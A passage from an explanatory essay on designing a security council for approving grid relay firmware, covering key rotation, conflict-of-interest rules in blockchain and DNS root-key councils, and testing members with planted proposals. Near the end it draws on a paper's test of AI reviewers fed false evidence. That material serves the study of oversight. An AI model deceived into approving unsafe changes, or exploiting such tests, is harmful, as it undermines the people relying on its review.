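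Random selection is also expensive, because the company would have to find, vet, train and equip 60 people instead of nine. With one vote a week, each person would serve about eight times a year and might forget the details of the relays between turns. Few countries may have 60 people who understand the relays and don't work for the company or its supplier.

A purely random draw could also undo the separation between employers. The company can avoid this by drawing three members from each of three lists of twenty. If all 12 compromised people worked for one employer, then they could fill at most three seats, too few to approve or block anything.

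### An adversary who moves from member to member

The limit of f compromised members usually applies to a single moment, but a council may last for years. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, studied an adversary who spreads from machine to machine. Every machine may be infected at some point, but only a limited share at any one time, because the defenders find and clean infected machines as fast as the adversary infects new ones. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues (2013), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, explain that the model limits how fast the adversary corrupts participants but not how many it corrupts in total.

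*Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how members who hold shares of a split key can periodically replace them without changing the key. In Shamir's scheme, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and the shares are other points on the curve. The members can add a random curve that crosses the axis at zero, which changes the shares but not the key. Old and new shares can't be combined to recover the key, so a thief has to steal k shares within one period.

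Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each month of secretly copying any given member's signing key. If the grid company never changes the keys, the attacker has a 29% chance of holding at least six of the nine after three years. If every member gets a new key each quarter and the old ones stop working, the chance of holding six at any time in those three years is about 0.004%. This assumes that members create the new keys on clean devices, because an attacker who still controls a member's phone will copy the new key too.

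When a member has been captured, only replacing them or removing the source of the influence solves the problem. Renewing their key does not, because a member who hopes for a job with the relay supplier will still hope for it with a new key, and a member under threat will still be under threat.

Replacing members has its own risks, because newcomers know less and an adversary may have helped to choose them. Short terms can also increase capture, since members who will soon need another job have more reason to please a future employer. The company could reduce this risk by barring members from working for the supplier for some years after they leave.

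Replacing only a few members at a time also helps. If the grid company fills three seats a year, an adversary who corrupts one round of appointments gets three votes, one short of a blocking group. The six remaining members can teach the newcomers how the council works. Optimism also had the members who joined its council in 2026 complete rehearsals before they took over, according to L2BEAT's *Governance Review 85*.

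### The rules that existing councils follow

Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, has a Security Council that can change the network's software immediately in an emergency, or after a delay otherwise. L2BEAT's requirements apply to networks that want its "Stage 1" rating, halfway between control by a few organisations and control by code alone. The internet's root key has two groups of outside volunteers, called trusted community representatives. One group is for routine signing and the other is for disaster recovery.

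| Group | Members | Approvals needed | Rule on outside members | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum Security Council | 12 | 9 | No more than three from one organisation | Two years |
| Councils under L2BEAT's Stage 1 rules | At least 8 | At least 75% | Members from one organisation count as one | No rule |
| Root key, routine signing | 7 at each of two sites | 3 of the 7 | None from the organisations that manage the root | Retirement possible after five years |
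| Root key, recovery | 7 | 5 | None from the organisations that manage the root | No limit |

Arbitrum Foundation's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* recommends that the holders of Arbitrum's digital tokens, who elect the council, choose no more than three members from any one organisation. Approval requires nine of the twelve members, so four can block a vote. The limit is meant to prevent any single organisation from controlling or vetoing a vote.

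Arbitrum elects six of the twelve members of its Security Council each year. In August 2026 it extended terms from one year to two, starting with the members elected that March, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council*. An adversary who won all six seats in one election could therefore block the council but not approve anything alone. Members can replace their own signing keys, but only after the same delays as an ordinary software change, which gives others time to notice if a thief is making the request.

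L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* doesn't limit how many votes one organisation can control. Instead, L2BEAT counts each organisation as one member and finds the smallest number of organisations that could reach the threshold together. Even the repaired grid council would count as only a two-of-three council, because any two of its three employers can approve an action. That 67% threshold is too low to qualify, and the company would also need at least eight members from separate organisations.

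Members from separate organisations can still share an interest. Base, a network run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, requires approval from nine of twelve parties, which are Coinbase and eleven separate organisations and individuals. But Base's *Security Council* lists "strong alignment with Base's mission and values" among its selection criteria, and its descriptions of the eleven link ten of them to Base, for example as businesses that run on the network or as former contributors. Many of them therefore have reasons to stay on good terms with Coinbase, though they may still be excellent reviewers.

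The rules for the root key exclude anyone affiliated with the organisations that manage the root: ICANN, its affiliate PTI and Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) also requires the volunteers to come from organisations separate from one another. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen officers from thirteen countries for routine signing. Eleven have started since 2022, but one has served since 2010, as have three of the seven recovery holders. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, at most one officer retires for length of service at each scheduled signing ceremony, so that the others can pass on what they know. Recovery holders might go years without using their shares, so each has to prove once a year that they still have theirs.

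A three-of-seven threshold works even if four officers can't travel, but it is low for protection against collusion. However, the officers can't access the key unsupervised, because the smart cards that activate it are in safe deposit boxes at the operator's own secure sites, and the officers hold the keys to the boxes. This protects against three dishonest officers, but it also means that a single problem at the operator's building could affect all seven cards.

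### Do outsiders know too little and take too long?

Separating members can reduce a council's expertise, because the people who understand a relay best may well work for the company or its supplier. Expertise on FDA committees fell after a law effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest.

Less expert members can still make a safer council if their mistakes are independent. Suppose nine company engineers each miss only 10% of flaws, but pressure from management makes them all approve the same 3% of bad actions. Their council will approve at least that 3%. Nine outsiders who each miss 30% of flaws, independently of one another, would approve about 2.5% of bad actions under the six-of-nine rule. They would also refuse more good actions. If each outsider approves 80% of good actions, their council approves 91%, compared with 99% for a council whose members each approve 90%. The outsiders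 would lose their safety advantage if they all relied on the same company briefing.

Outsiders can have technical expertise. According to L2BEAT, voters on Arbitrum now choose council members mainly for their technical ability, and almost all members check proposals with their own software. In most of the councils L2BEAT reviewed, at least one person seemed to examine each proposal in some depth. At Scroll, outside reviewers often found errors in the instructions the team had written for them, and once found a wrongly set permission that the team had to fix. However, one careful member can't block a vote alone, so the others have to take that member's objections seriously.

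The root key's volunteers help with a planned procedure and confirm that the staff carried it out properly, so IANA does not treat technical knowledge as the main criterion for choosing them. The grid council needs more technical knowledge because it has to judge whether firmware is safe. It could fill most of its seats with engineers from universities, regulators and other grid operators, and have the company's own specialists answer questions without voting.

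The objection about speed is harder to answer. Arbitrum's council takes at least 24 hours on average to act, and usually longer. L2BEAT warns that this may be too slow in an emergency, and recommends leaving urgent, temporary measures to the operator. At Optimism, for example, the foundation can pause the network at once. The pause expires after six months, the council can lift it earlier, and the foundation can't impose another without the council's approval.

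The grid company's separate route for urgent requests could work the same way. Control-room engineers could isolate a substation for a few hours, but keeping it isolated for longer would require a council vote. The council would then never have to vote within the hour, and its members could take two days to decide on firmware.

### Testing the council with planted proposals

All these choices depend on how often members err and how often they err together, and the company can measure this only by testing the members. The 120 tasks for AI reviewers in He and Yu's paper are a good model for such a test. Eighty of the proposals are unsafe and forty are safe, so a reviewer who approves or refuses everything would do badly. Each task with an unsafe proposal includes one false set of evidence and two true ones.

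The same tasks can show whether separation works. He and Yu plan to give three reviewers the false evidence in one version of the test and give each reviewer a different set of evidence in another. The grid company could run both versions with people. If six members approve a flawed update when all nine read the false report, but only three do when the evidence is divided, the company has direct evidence that separating its sources helps.

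When members tend to make the same errors, a test of their judgment is less informative than the number of votes suggests. If nine members each review 60 flawed proposals, they cast 540 votes. If each member wrongly approves about 20% and their errors are independent, the test estimates that rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.2, the 540 votes give only as much information as about 208 independent votes, and the margin grows to 5.4 points.

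The company can often detect this kind of correlation with fewer tests. If errors were independent, mistaken approvals would average 1.8 per test, with a variance of 1.44. A correlation of 0.2 leaves the average unchanged but raises the variance to 3.74, because hardly any members make the mistake in many tests and half the council makes it in a few. Twenty tests would usually be enough to see the difference when some flaws are harder to spot than others.

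Random tests could easily miss a rare cause that fools everyone. If a misleading briefing deceives all nine members in 5% of cases, there is a 36% chance that twenty random tests will include no such case. The company should therefore plant a false briefing or a corrupted laboratory report and count how many members approve. This would show how far the error spreads among members, but not how often real briefings are misleading. To estimate that, the company would need to compare past briefings with what later happened.

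Frequent tests make members more careful, so the results are weak evidence of how an untested council would perform. But if the company never stops testing, and members can't tell the tests from real proposals, the extra care is part of how the council normally performs, which is a good reason to keep testing.

The tests need strong safeguards because a planted proposal contains firmware that could damage the grid. The company could sign test files with a key that the relays don't accept, so that even an approved test can't be installed. Members must not be able to see which key was used, and one person outside the council should keep the list of tests.

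No test of this kind measures whether members would take a bribe or give in to a threat. The company could send someone to offer them money, but members who learned of this might stop reporting real offers because they would assume each one was another test.
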